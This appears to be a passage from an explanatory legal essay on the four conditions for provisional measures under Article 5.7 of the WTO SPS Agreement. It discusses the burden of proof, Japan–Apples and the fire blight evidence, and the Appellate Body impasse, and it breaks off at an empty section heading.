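# The Four Conditions for Provisional Measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO SPS Agreement

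## What Article 5.7 says and where it sits in the SPS Agreement

The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS Agreement) is a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty that took effect on 1 January 1995. It covers trade restrictions that governments impose to protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, and "phytosanitary" refers to plant health. The agreement generally requires these restrictions to have scientific support. Article 5.7 is an exception that lets a government act provisionally on the information it has when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided it meets four conditions at the same time.

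Prévost (2003), in *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, a training module for the UN's trade and development body, traces the SPS Agreement to a worry about farm trade. Governments were opening their agricultural markets in the same round of talks, from 1986 to 1993, and feared that health rules really meant to shield local farmers would undo those gains. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government had to justify a health measure only if the measure discriminated, but a rule can keep imports out while treating everyone alike on paper. The SPS Agreement therefore covers both discriminatory and non-discriminatory measures. Governments also wanted to keep their own standards. The WTO's introductory web page, *Sanitary and phytosanitary measures*, describes the problem as how to give a country's consumers food that is safe by the standards it considers appropriate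 while stopping strict rules from becoming an excuse for protecting domestic producers.

### What counts as an SPS measure

The SPS Agreement applies to any SPS measure that directly or indirectly affects international trade. The trade requirement is easy to meet because the government only has to apply the measure to imports, and nobody has to prove that imports fell. Prévost knew of no SPS case up to 2003 in which the parties had disputed whether a measure affected trade.

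Annex A defines an SPS measure by its purpose. A measure qualifies if it aims to protect animals or plants from pests and diseases, or to protect people or animals from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or feed. It also qualifies if it aims to protect people from pests or from diseases carried by animals, plants or their products, or to limit other damage from pests. In every case, the government must be protecting its own territory. An SPS measure can take almost any form, including laws, quarantine treatments, testing, certification, production methods and food-safety labels.

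Many health rules fall outside this list. Prévost gives the example of a ban on products containing asbestos, which protects health but has nothing to do with pests or food. A label for organically grown vegetables is also outside the list, because it informs shoppers but does not protect them from a listed risk. Such rules generally come under a less strict treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. Prévost also thought that a tribunal would judge a measure's purpose from its wording, design and effect, because otherwise a government could escape the SPS Agreement by denying its aim. A government can invoke Article 5.7 only for an SPS measure.

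### The bargain between protection and science

Each government chooses the level of safety it aims for, which the treaty calls the appropriate level of protection. According to a note in Annex A, many governments call this the "acceptable level of risk". The level of protection is separate from the measure used to achieve it. For example, a country whose chosen level is no new orchard pests could ban, fumigate or inspect foreign fruit. Under Article 3.3, a government may aim higher than international standards, such as those the Codex Alimentarius Commission sets for food.

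Under the basic rule in Article 2.2, governments may apply an SPS measure only as far as health protection requires, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". In *Japan–Agricultural Products II*, the United States challenged Japan's requirement that exporters test their pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit. The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal tribunal, ruled in 1999 that for evidence to be sufficient, there must be "a rational or objective relationship" between the measure and the evidence. Whether there is one depends on the case, in particular on the nature of the measure and the quality and quantity of the evidence.

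Article 5.1 makes the duty more specific by requiring governments to base their SPS measures on a risk assessment, "as appropriate to the circumstances". Annex A describes two kinds of assessment. For a pest or disease, the assessor evaluates how likely it is to enter, establish itself or spread, given the measures the importing country might apply, and what the biological and economic consequences would be. Showing that the pest could arrive is not enough. The wording is looser for food and feed, where the assessor evaluates the "potential for adverse effects" on human or animal health.

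In *EC–Hormones* (1998), a dispute over hormone-treated meat, the Appellate Body rejected the idea that a risk assessment must match mainstream scientific opinion. It accepted that governments may act in good faith on a divergent view from "qualified and respected scientists", as quoted in a summary of the ruling held by the University of Reading. This narrows the role of Article 5.7, because a government with a sound minority assessment may be able to satisfy Article 5.1 without it.

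### The two sentences of Article 5.7

Under the first sentence of Article 5.7, a member "may provisionally adopt" SPS measures "where relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". It may do so "on the basis of available pertinent information", which can include information from international organisations and from the measures that other members apply.

The second sentence requires a government that has adopted a provisional measure to look for the further information it needs for "a more objective assessment of risk". The government must also review the measure "accordingly within a reasonable period of time".

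Read together, the sentences yield the four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on available pertinent information.
3. The government seeks the additional information that a more objective risk assessment needs.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A government must meet the first two conditions to adopt a provisional measure and the last two to keep it. The Appellate Body set out this four-part reading in 1999 and held that a government must meet all four. The first two can be met on the day the government acts, but the last two depend on what it does afterwards, so a measure that was lawful when adopted can become unlawful through neglect.

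Under Article 5.7, the goal of the research is a more objective assessment of risk. This refers back to Article 5.1, since the government is supposed to be working towards the assessment it could not yet make. The word "accordingly" ties the review to the research, so a review that ignored what the government had learned since adoption would be hard to reconcile with the text.

Article 2.2 ends by banning measures maintained without sufficient evidence, "except as provided for in paragraph 7 of Article 5". In *Japan–Agricultural Products II* the Appellate Body called Article 5.7 a "qualified exemption" from that ban. It also concluded that the ban should not be read too loosely, because if panels accepted almost any evidence as sufficient under Article 2.2, no government would ever need the exemption and Article 5.7 would become meaningless.

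The exemption covers only scientific support. The treaty's other duties still apply, and several of them matter to a government acting quickly. Article 2.3 forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where similar conditions prevail. Under Article 5.6, the measure must not restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires. A footnote explains that a measure fails this test if another measure is reasonably available, achieves the same level of protection, and is significantly less restrictive to trade. Under Article 5.8, an exporting country whose trade suffers can ask for the reasons behind a measure that does not follow an international standard, and the government must give them.

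Annex B also imposes duties of notice. Normally a government announces a proposed regulation early enough for other members to comment before it is final. If an urgent health problem arises or threatens to arise, the government may skip whichever steps it finds necessary, but it must then notify the other members immediately, describe the problem, and take their comments into account afterwards.

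### Precaution and the hormones ruling

Under the precautionary principle, a government may act against a serious threat before it has full scientific certainty. The principle's place in WTO law was one of the main questions in *EC–Hormones*, in which the United States and Canada challenged a ban by the European Communities (EC), as the European Union was then known at the WTO, on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EC expressly did not rely on Article 5.7, although it invoked the article for part of its ban in a second hormones dispute a decade later. It argued that precaution had become a general customary rule of international law, or at least a general principle, and that Articles 5.1 and 5.2 therefore allowed a government to act before all scientists agreed on the "possibility and magnitude" of a risk. The United States replied that precaution was more an "approach" than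 a principle. Canada thought it might become a principle of law.

The Appellate Body's 1998 report is still the starting point on the precautionary principle. The Appellate Body declined to decide the principle's status in general international law, which it considered "unnecessary, and probably imprudent". It did find that the principle "finds reflection in Article 5.7". The preamble and Article 3.3 also reflect it, because they recognise a government's right to choose a more cautious level of protection than international standards imply. But the Appellate Body held that the treaty did not make the principle a ground for justifying measures that breach its other provisions. The principle could not override Articles 5.1 and 5.2, and the EC lost on this point.

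The Appellate Body gave cautious governments some support when it wrote that a panel deciding whether there is sufficient scientific evidence should bear in mind that responsible governments commonly act with prudence where damage to human health would be irreversible, for instance where people would die. Prévost infers that the more serious the risk, the easier it will be to prove that the evidence is sufficient. That seems a fair reading, but the passage is about how a panel weighs evidence under Article 2.2 and does not create a separate defence. In a later article, Prévost (2005) adds that the negotiators did not specifically intend to incorporate the precautionary principle, even if Article 5.7 came to reflect it "in some form".

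A general appeal to precaution does not justify a measure that lacks a risk assessment. The government has to invoke Article 5.7 and meet its conditions, including the two that require it to seek more information and to review the measure within a reasonable period of time.

### How a dispute runs, and where it can stop

A WTO dispute starts with consultations between the governments. If these fail, the complaining government can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all WTO members sit, to set up a panel. The panel is the first body to hear the case, and it finds the facts. The responding government can block the first request for a panel but not the second. For example, after consultations with Brazil failed in September, the United States objected on 24 November 2026 to Brazil's first request for a panel on additional US duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel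 regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

Under Article 11.2, panels in SPS disputes should seek scientific advice from experts they choose in consultation with the parties. In *EC–Hormones*, the panel used five scientists and a technical expert from Codex. The EC complained that the panel should have deferred to the EC's scientific judgment. The Appellate Body disagreed, but it also did not want panels to redo a government's scientific work. Panels must instead make an "objective assessment of the facts", a standard between those two approaches.

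Appeals cover only questions of law, so a panel's view of the science is very hard to overturn. In the same WTO report, one expert, Dr Lucier, had estimated a risk of between zero and one in a million from the small fraction of oestrogens that farmers add to promote growth. The panel misread this as the risk from all the oestrogens in treated meat. The Appellate Body agreed that this was a mistake but let it stand, because the panel had neither deliberately disregarded evidence nor been so grossly negligent that it amounted to bad faith. A government defending a provisional measure should therefore assume that it has one chance to explain its evidence to the panel.

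After the panel reports, the Dispute Settlement Body adopts the report and it becomes binding, unless one side appeals. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) explains that three Appellate Body members would normally hear the appeal, and that the panel report remains unadopted until the appeal is over. The terms of two of the last three members ended in December 2019, and the EU dates the loss of a working Appellate Body to 11 December of that year in *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a tribunal with no members and leave the case there indefinitely, which trade lawyers call an appeal "into the void".

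There is little sign that the Appellate Body's vacancies will be filled. At the November 2026 meeting, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling them. The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to. It says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Members are discussing reforms, including making panel reports final, but the WTO's General Council ended a two-day meeting in October without concrete decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

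In 2020, some WTO members set up a substitute appeal system, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants can take appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the arrangement to 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU, China, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom take part. The United States does not. It was not among the participants whose ministers issued the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) in March, and only Cambodia has joined since.

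That absence matters for Article 5.7 because the United States brought the two disputes that did most to define the four conditions, both against Japan. If it won such a case before a panel today, Japan could appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal, and the panel's ruling would not become binding.

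## The order of the inquiry and who must prove what

The Appellate Body set out the four-part test in its 1999 report on *Japan–Agricultural Products II*, where it called the conditions "clearly cumulative in nature" and "equally important". A measure that fails any one of them does not qualify under Article 5.7, however well it meets the others.

The Appellate Body's list misquotes the treaty. Article 5.7 lets a government act where scientific *evidence* is insufficient, but the Appellate Body wrote "relevant scientific information". The difference could matter because condition two requires the government to have pertinent information. A government can have useful information without having the evidence a risk assessment needs, but it can hardly base a measure on information it lacks. The Appellate Body restored "evidence" without comment in the WTO's *Japan* (2003), its report on *Japan–Apples*,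 a dispute over Japanese controls on American apples. A footnote to this restatement links conditions three and four to the measure's maintenance, which preserves the distinction between conditions for adopting a measure and conditions for keeping it. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, a critique of the case law, thought the restatement had lost that distinction.

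### One failed condition is enough

In 1999 Japan argued that the exemption in Article 2.2 referred only to the first sentence of Article 5.7, so a government that met the first two conditions would keep its exemption whatever it did afterwards. The Appellate Body found no basis for this reading in either article. Article 2.2 refers to Article 5.7 as a whole, and the words "in such circumstances" link the second sentence of Article 5.7 to the first.

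Because failing one condition is enough to decide the claim, a panel may start with any of them. The 1999 panel assumed for the sake of argument that Japan met conditions one and two, and found that it failed the other two. The EC, a third party, called this "in principle, unsatisfactory", because Article 5.7's first sentence sets out when the provision applies at all. The Appellate Body saw no error. It had already held, in a dispute over poultry, that a panel need address only the arguments necessary to resolve a claim. The *Japan–Apples* panel found that Japan failed condition one and did not examine the others. The Appellate Body agreed, so it did not examine them either.

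A complaining government therefore needs to show only that a measure clearly fails one condition, and it can choose the one that is easiest to prove, while a ministry drafting a measure needs documentation for all four. Ending the analysis once one condition fails also leaves legal questions undecided, and neither of the Japanese disputes produced a ruling on condition two.

It can also leave the losing government unsure how to comply. Lang points out that after the 1999 ruling, Japan could not tell whether better research and a prompt review would have been enough to justify its testing rule, or whether the rule would still have failed condition one. A few months earlier, in *Australia–Salmon*, the Appellate Body had said that panels should make enough findings for a government to know how to comply.

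### An exception or a right

The party with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. In WTO disputes, a party must prove any claim or defence it puts forward. The complainant begins by making a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence and argument to win unless the other side rebuts it. It is less clear whether Article 5.7 is a defence.

If Article 5.7 is an exception, the complainant must show that the measure lacks the scientific support that Articles 2.2 and 5.1 require, and the defending government must then prove that it meets all four conditions. If Article 5.7 is a right, the complainant must also show that the government exceeded that right by failing at least one condition. In theory, this difference matters a good deal, because the conditions are cumulative and a complainant with the burden has to prove only one failure.

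The panel in *EC–Biotech* (2006), a dispute over European restrictions on genetically modified crops, chose the second answer. *Precaution as an Autonomous Right in the SPS Agreement* (Oliva 2006) traces the panel's reasoning to a test from an earlier case on tariff preferences. The test applies when one provision permits conduct that another would forbid and one of them refers to the other. The complainant must prove a breach of the permissive provision only if the text suggests that the prohibition does not apply to the conduct. The panel thought that the "except as provided for" clause in Article 2.2 suggested this, and it called Article 5.7 a "qualified right". It reached the same result for Article 5.1, which does not mention Article 5.7, by treating "a more objective assessment of risk" in Article 5.7 as an implied reference to the assessment that Article 5.1 requires.

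Canada, one of the complainants, had objected to comparing Article 5.7 with Article 3.3, which gives governments the right to aim higher than international standards. Canada argued that a government can choose to use Article 3.3 freely and permanently, while Article 5.7 is a temporary solution that must eventually give way to the ordinary rules. The panel accepted that the provisions differed in substance but did not think this made Article 5.7 an exception.

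Although the panel had found that Article 5.7 was a right, it began with Article 5.1 and planned to turn to Article 5.7 only if a measure failed there, which is the order Oliva would expect for an exception. Broude (2007), in *Genetically modified rules*, finds the distinction between a right and an exception awkward. Tribunals had used it mainly to allocate the burden of proof, but the panel used it to decide which articles applied.

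Three years earlier, Japan had carried the burden in *Japan–Apples*, but that case is weak authority for a general rule. Japan mainly argued that it had sufficient evidence under Article 2.2, and pleaded Article 5.7 only in the alternative. The Appellate Body noted that the panel had put the burden on Japan "in this particular context", and that Japan had not challenged this on appeal. A government that relies on Article 5.7 from the outset would have a better argument for leaving the burden with the complainant.

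The question arose again in *US–Continued Suspension*, where, unusually, the EC was the complainant even though its own measure was at issue. It argued that the United States and Canada had to end their trade retaliation because a new European law, which included a provisional ban on meat from cattle treated with five hormones, had corrected its earlier breach. The panel accepted that whoever challenges the use of Article 5.7 should make a prima facie case that the evidence is sufficient. But it also expected the EC to prove its own allegations, and it relied on presumptions of good faith on each side that "eventually 'neutralized' each other".

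In its report on the appeal, *United States* (2008), the Appellate Body found that the panel had allocated the burden of proof wrongly under both Article 5.1 and Article 5.7. It complained that it was hard to understand "which party had the burden of proving which allegation", and added that a presumption of good faith did not settle whether the new law actually complied. The panel had also declared the EC's case refuted before analysing it.

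The EC still had to identify the gaps in the evidence that kept it from making a sufficiently objective risk assessment, because it claimed to have corrected an earlier breach. The panel was entitled to limit its review to those gaps. The parties had argued about whether Article 5.7 was a right or an exemption, but the Appellate Body reasoned from the EC's position as a government claiming to have complied and did not settle the general question. The *EC–Biotech* panel report, which nobody appealed, therefore remains the clearest authority for putting the burden on the complainant. Mercurio and Shao (2010) had reason to write, in *A Precautionary Approach to Decision Making*, that balancing caution against other trade duties "has not made for fluid jurisprudence".

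### How much the burden matters

A government that does not bear the burden of proof on a claim must still prove the facts it relies on. In *Japan–Apples*, the United States based its case on the ripe, healthy-looking apples that it normally exports. Japan replied that other apples might enter through handling errors or illegal acts. The Appellate Body held that Japan had to prove this, and that the United States did not have to disprove every conceivable way the disease might arrive.

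Oliva doubts that the debate over whether Article 5.7 is a right or an exception will change many outcomes. Both sides must cooperate in producing evidence, panels consult their own experts, and a complainant needs only a prima facie case before the defender has to answer. She cites the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn, who considers the burden of "academic interest only" once the evidence is complete and clear. Classifying Article 5.7 as an exception would not make its conditions stricter either, since the Appellate Body held in *EC–Hormones* that calling a provision an exception does not by itself justify a narrower reading.

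Oliva may be too confident in expecting disputes under Article 5.7 to follow this pattern. The first condition depends on whether a body of science can support a risk assessment, and good scientists can disagree about that. A panel is more likely to find the evidence evenly balanced on that question than on whether a government published a rule, and if it does, the burden of proof would decide the case.

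### Proving that evidence is missing

*Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?* (Vecchione, 2012) argues that reallocating the burden of proof would have made almost no difference in *EC–Biotech*. If the panel had started with Article 5.7 and made the complainants show that the evidence was sufficient, they could have pointed to international standards and existing risk assessments, some of them by the EC's own scientific committees. The EC would then have had to undermine those assessments. In practice, the panel would have looked for new scientific findings. Findings strong enough to overturn an accepted assessment come close to being sufficient evidence themselves, so the EC would have had to produce conclusive science to show that the existing science was inconclusive.

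She addresses this problem by distinguishing two stages in how scientific knowledge is overturned. In the first, which she calls disruption, researchers raise doubts about the methods, scope or data of earlier work. In the second, counter-evidence, they replace the earlier conclusion with a new one. On her account, the *EC–Biotech* panel asked only for counter-evidence, while the Appellate Body in *US–Continued Suspension* accepted that disruption could be enough if it came from a qualified and respected source.

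Vecchione's trap is real but narrower than her title suggests. It affects a government that has to argue against an existing risk assessment. Where none exists, the complainant has much less to point to, and the defending government can prove a gap in an ordinary way. It can go through the steps of a risk assessment, show which lack usable data, and ask independent scientists to confirm it. The duty to name the insufficiencies, which the Appellate Body imposed on the EC in 2008, calls for much the same exercise.

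A general appeal to uncertainty is not enough. In *Japan–Apples*, Japan said questions about how the disease spread remained unresolved. The panel found a large volume of relevant research on those questions, and Japan did not persuade it that the research was inconclusive or unreliable.

### When a government neglects research or review

Lang raises a problem with treating all four conditions alike. A government might adopt a measure when the evidence really is insufficient and base it on pertinent information, but then fail to do the research or carry out the review. It would plainly have breached the second sentence of Article 5.7. The question is whether the measure itself would also become unlawful.

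Under the *EC–Biotech* panel's approach, a measure that fails any of the four conditions is not covered by Article 5.7, so Articles 2.2 and 5.1 apply to it. The government then needs sufficient scientific evidence and a risk assessment, and by assumption it has neither. The panel did not accept the EC's argument that such a measure would breach only Article 5.7.

Lang prefers a version of the milder view. He reads the first sentence of Article 5.7 as granting a right and the second as adding separate duties for any government that uses it. On his reading, a government that neglects those duties is in breach and can face the usual WTO sanctions until it fulfils them, but it keeps the measure in the meantime.

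Under the first sentence of Article 5.7, a government "may" act, and under the second it "shall" seek information and review the measure. He argues that if the drafters had wanted the right to act to depend on the research, they could have written "provided that". He also thinks the current approach is perverse, because a country could lose a well-founded protection for failing to meet the second sentence's duties even though the danger was no smaller. He admits that a government could sometimes comply without withdrawing the measure, but some governments may lack the money or technical means to do the research.

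Lang also sees a logical flaw in the current approach, because Article 5.1 would demand a risk assessment when nobody can carry one out. This seems overstated. Article 5.1 only forbids keeping a measure without an assessment, so a government can always comply by dropping the measure. That outcome is harsh, but Lang has already counted its harshness against the current approach.

In 1999, the United States made the main opposing argument, warning that Japan's reading would leave Article 5.7 "drained of content" and let governments keep provisional measures indefinitely. Lang answers that conditions one and two already guard against abuse, and that weak enforcement should be fixed by supervising the research better. His first point is unconvincing because a government that does no research helps to keep the evidence insufficient, so unless somebody else fills the gap, it can go on meeting condition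 one through its own neglect. The threat of losing the measure gives the government a reason to do the research.

The 1999 dispute did not test Lang's example directly, because the panel never decided whether Japan met conditions one and two. But the Appellate Body made research and review conditions of keeping a measure, which is hard to reconcile with Lang's reading. Lang notes that late research might not justify keeping the measure, because the treaty requires the review "within a reasonable period of time" and a government that starts only after losing a case may already have exceeded that period.

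## Condition one: evidence too weak for a risk assessment

*Japan–Apples*, in 2003, was the first WTO ruling on how weak the evidence has to be before a government may use Article 5.7. The panel in *Japan–Agricultural Products II* had left the question open because Japan failed the conditions on research and review. *Japan–Apples* concerned a plant disease that scientists had studied for two centuries.

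### Fire blight and Japan's rules

Fire blight is a bacterial disease of apples, pears and related plants, first reported in New York's Hudson River Valley in 1793. Infected flowers and shoots wither and darken, leaves look scorched, and a severe infection can kill the tree. The bacteria spend the winter in cankers, sunken wounds in the bark. In warm, wet spring weather the cankers ooze, and wind, rain, insects and birds carry the ooze to open flowers. Infected young apples turn brown or black, shrivel, and often stay on the branch.

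The disease reached New Zealand in 1919, Great Britain in 1957 and Egypt in 1964, and later spread across much of Europe. The two governments disagreed about whether it had ever entered Japan, but the United States accepted for the purposes of the case that Japan was free of it.

Japan's plant protection law of 1950 bans imports of plants that can carry any of 15 listed pests, including fire blight. Japan can lift the ban for a particular product if the exporting government proposes an alternative and proves that it protects Japan as well as the ban does. American apples came in on those terms from 1994, under ten requirements that the WTO's panel report sets out in detail. In substance, they were:

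- The apples had to come from orchards that the US Department of Agriculture had designated as free of fire blight, which in practice meant orchards in Washington and Oregon. The orchard could contain no infected plants and no host plants other than apple trees.
- A buffer zone 500 metres wide had to surround the orchard. One diseased plant in the zone disqualified the whole orchard.
- Officials had to inspect the orchard and the zone at least three times a year, when the trees were in blossom, when the fruit was small, and at harvest. They had to return after any strong storm.
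- Packers had to soak the apples in a chlorine solution, disinfect the harvest containers and the packing house, and keep fruit for Japan apart from other fruit.
- American officials had to certify all this, and Japanese officials had to confirm the certificates and inspect the packing houses.

Japan pointed out that the United States had itself proposed the rules it was challenging. The United States replied that it had agreed to them only because the alternative was a complete ban, and that it had never accepted that the science supported them. The panel treated the ten requirements as a single measure.

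### What the experts said about healthy-looking apples

The United States said that it exported only "mature, symptomless" apples. For such an apple to start an outbreak in Japan, it would have to carry bacteria at harvest, the bacteria would have to survive storage and shipping, and something would then have to move them from the apple to a living host plant. The panel called this sequence the pathway and asked four scientists, Drs Geider, Hale, Hayward and Smith, about each step.

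The scientists knew of no good evidence that ripe, healthy-looking apples carry the bacteria inside them. Japan relied on a 1990 study by van der Zwet and colleagues that had found bacteria in harvested fruit. But the study had not recorded how ripe the apples were or whether they looked healthy, and it combined experiments from different places and conditions. The experts found it unconvincing. Bacteria on the skin were possible but very rare, even close to diseased trees. Researchers had examined 30,900 ripe, symptomless apples picked within 300 metres of a source of infection. None of those kept in cold storage developed the disease, and the researchers did not find the bacterium in any of those they cut open.

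The last step looked no more likely. Dr Hale reported that large experiments designed to produce infection from contaminated fruit had all failed. The four experts agreed that nothing suggested ripe apples had ever brought fire blight to a new area, and they called the likelihood "negligible". Dr Hayward put that likelihood at between zero and one in a million. Dr Smith saw no need to invoke such an improbable route when others, chiefly infected planting material, were more probable.

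None of these experts was comfortable with Japan removing every control in one step, given its island environment and climate, and they advised against exporting apples from badly infected orchards. Dr Smith reminded the panel that inspectors always miss something, so any system of checks carries a small risk.

The two requirements that the panel examined most closely, the buffer zone and the three inspections, had little support. A buffer zone helps when officials are trying to eradicate fire blight or keep a nursery free of it for years. Dr Smith doubted that an orchard needed one, because bacteria from outside would first have to establish themselves among the trees and could not reach the fruit until the following season at the earliest. One study Japan cited traced the bacteria for 250 metres in humid weather, half the width of the zone. All the experts thought that three inspections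 were more than necessary to detect a significant infection.

The panel concluded that the measure was "clearly disproportionate" to a negligible risk, and so lacked the sufficient scientific evidence required by Article 2.2. The panel then turned to Japan's fallback argument under Article 5.7.

### The panel and the 200 years of study

The panel rejected Japan's fallback argument that evidence insufficient for Article 2.2 is also insufficient for Article 5.7. Under Article 2.2, a panel looks at whether the evidence supports the measure, while under Article 5.7 it looks at all the relevant evidence about the risk, including evidence against the measure. A government can therefore lose under both articles when scientists know a great deal about the risk and most of the evidence does not support the measure.

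The WTO panel thought that the drafters had meant Article 5.7 for cases with "little, or no, reliable evidence", and concluded that Japan's case, which concerned fire blight, was plainly not one of them. Scientific studies and practical experience had accumulated "for the past 200 years", their quality was high, and the experts were growing more confident in them, partly because of new DNA-based methods.

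Japan wanted the panel to disregard any evidence that appeared after the SPS Agreement took effect in 1995. The panel refused and decided to judge the evidence as it stood at the time of the dispute. It reasoned that a government could otherwise keep a provisional measure indefinitely by pointing to what scientists had not known when the treaty began.

The panel's approach fits awkwardly with the idea that condition one concerns only the adoption of a measure. A government could act on a real gap in the evidence and still fail condition one in a dispute years later because other researchers had since filled that gap. It would have little reason to object, since the fourth condition would have required it to review the measure in light of the same research. But to defend the measure, a ministry would need a record of later research as well as of what scientists knew at adoption.

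### Insufficient for what?

On appeal, Japan argued that the panel had read Article 5.7 too narrowly by looking at evidence "in general" about fire blight. It said the panel should have asked whether the evidence was sufficient for a particular measure or a particular risk. Even extensive research on a disease can leave particular questions open. Japan said it was still unclear what happens to the bacteria inside an apple as it ripens, and whether bacteria could get from an imported apple to a Japanese tree.

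The Appellate Body considered this contrast between general and specific evidence misplaced. It explained in its report that a panel cannot judge evidence in the abstract, because evidence is always relevant to something and insufficient for something. It then looked to the surrounding text to determine what the evidence must be sufficient for. The title of Article 5 refers to the assessment of risk, the duty in Article 5.1 informs the rest of the article, and the research that Article 5.7 requires is meant to serve a risk assessment.

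The Appellate Body considers evidence insufficient if, taken as a whole, it does not allow, "in quantitative or qualitative terms", an adequate risk assessment as required by Article 5.1 and defined in Annex A. For a plant disease, that means evaluating the likelihood that the disease will enter, establish itself or spread. The evidence used may be general or specific.

Under this definition, a government can meet the condition even when thousands of papers exist on a disease, if none of them allows anyone to estimate the risk from the product at issue. But it cannot rely on a narrow gap in the evidence if an assessor can estimate the risk without filling it. Japan's question about ripening concerned such a gap. Scientists might not know exactly how the bacteria disappear from an apple as it matures, but if tests on thousands of ripe apples keep failing to find them, the assessor can still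 estimate the risk.

Japan would have lost on its own approach too, because the panel had found ample research on both of its specific questions.

A risk assessment can be qualitative, so a government cannot claim that the evidence is insufficient merely because nobody can quantify the risk. An assessment may be possible if a competent scientist can responsibly describe the likelihood as high, low or negligible and explain why.

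### An assessment that could be done, and one that Japan did badly

The test is whether an adequate risk assessment is possible, so it depends on what makes an assessment adequate. Japan's attempt at one shows how much the Annex A definition requires.

Japan had produced an assessment in 1999, but the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that it was inadequate. It combined the risks from every plant that can carry fire blight, although the risk varies greatly between plants and nursery stock is a known source of outbreaks. Its discussion of apples showed that the disease could arrive but did not properly evaluate the probability of this. It also considered only the rules already in force, not others that Japan might apply. Two of the experts thought Japan had prejudged the outcome, and Dr Smith said the assessment's main aim was to show that each existing requirement was "effective in some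 respect".

The Appellate Body used an example from outside farming to explain why a risk assessment must be specific. The "risk of cancer" has meaning only when the harm is connected to a cause, as in the "risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes". A government may organise its assessment around a disease or a product, as long as it evaluates how likely the disease is to arrive by each possible route.

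Japan thus lacked an adequate risk assessment even though the evidence allowed one. A ministry relying on Article 5.7 therefore cannot establish that the evidence is insufficient just by showing that its own scientists have produced no assessment, or a poor one. It must explain why competent scientists with access to everything published could not have produced an adequate assessment.

Japan also objected that the panel could not rely on the 200 years of history because the United States had never argued from it. The Appellate Body replied that the panel could rely on it because it was relevant and came from evidence in the case. The Appellate Body's reasoning relies on the quantity and quality of the evidence and on what an assessor could do with it, so the age of the research is not the test.

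### New uncertainty and unresolved uncertainty

Japan also distinguished "new uncertainty" from "unresolved uncertainty". New uncertainty arises when someone identifies a new risk and there is little or no reliable evidence about it. Unresolved uncertainty remains when scientists have studied a risk for a long time and the evidence still does not settle it. Japan argued that the panel's phrase "little, or no, reliable evidence" covered only new uncertainty, and that nothing in Article 5.7 excluded unresolved uncertainty.

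The Appellate Body read Article 5.7 as referring to insufficient scientific evidence, not uncertainty. According to its report, the two concepts "are not interchangeable".

The report says little about how insufficient evidence differs from uncertainty, but the difference is easy to see in practice. Insufficient evidence always leaves people uncertain, but uncertainty often remains after a good risk assessment, and describing it is part of the assessor's job. An assessor might conclude that an outbreak is very unlikely, add that two steps in the pathway are poorly understood, and still give the government a sound basis for a decision. In *EC–Hormones*, the Appellate Body pointed out that science can never provide absolute certainty that a substance will not have harmful effects, and it held that this kind of "theoretical uncertainty" is not what a risk assessment is about. Because some uncertainty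 always remains, every government could use Article 5.7 all the time if uncertainty were enough.

The Appellate Body rejected Japan's argument but then added an important qualification. It stressed the word "reliable" in the panel's phrase, and did not read the panel as excluding cases where there is more than a minimal amount of evidence but the evidence "has not led to reliable or conclusive results". The panel had said much the same in its reply to Japan's comments on the draft report, where it explained that Article 5.7 could apply when scientists have done a great deal of research on an issue without producing reliable evidence.

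A long history of research therefore does not rule out a provisional measure. Article 5.7 covers what Japan called unresolved uncertainty when years of research have produced no evidence that an assessor can rely on. Japan lost because research on fire blight had produced such evidence.

In *Japan–Apples*, the Appellate Body was discussing uncertainty. Its ruling that scientific controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient came later, in *US–Continued Suspension* (2008), so *Japan–Apples* is the wrong case to cite for that point.

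Japan also claimed to face new uncertainty. It argued that removing its controls would create a situation nobody had studied, and it cited the experts' caution as evidence. The Appellate Body did not address this argument separately under Article 5.7. Elsewhere in the report, however, it observed that the experts were worried about the effects of removing most or all controls, not about whether apples could transmit the disease. Both experts Japan quoted thought transmission was unlikely. Japan's argument would also allow any old restriction to qualify as a response to new uncertainty, because nobody can have studied what happens after a country lifts a restriction it has never lifted.

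### Would disputed risks fall through the cracks?

Prévost (2005), in *What Role for the Precautionary Principle in WTO Law After Japan-Apples?*, welcomes this reading of condition one because she thinks it keeps Article 5.7 from becoming a loophole for governments that disregard existing science. She also thinks Japan had no reason to fear that no provision would cover unresolved uncertainty. A government can use Article 5.7 if the uncertainty comes from unreliable or inconclusive evidence. If scientists disagree, it can adopt a minority view from a respected source and rely on Article 5.1, as *EC–Hormones* allows. Three years before the Appellate Body ruled on scientific controversy, she wrote that Article 5.7 does not cover conflicts between proper risk assessments.

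Prévost's two routes cover most cases but leave a gap. To use Article 5.1, a government needs a minority *assessment* that is as specific as any other. Suppose that respected scientists seriously doubt the mainstream assessment of a disease but have not produced a rival estimate. Their doubts are not a risk assessment, so the government cannot rely on them under Article 5.1. It can use Article 5.7 only if the doubts are strong enough to make the existing evidence unreliable. The best defence of her position is that doubts that leave the existing evidence reliable give a government little reason to restrict trade. How strong the doubts must be is a question for cases in which an assessment already exists.

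### Risk and ambiguity

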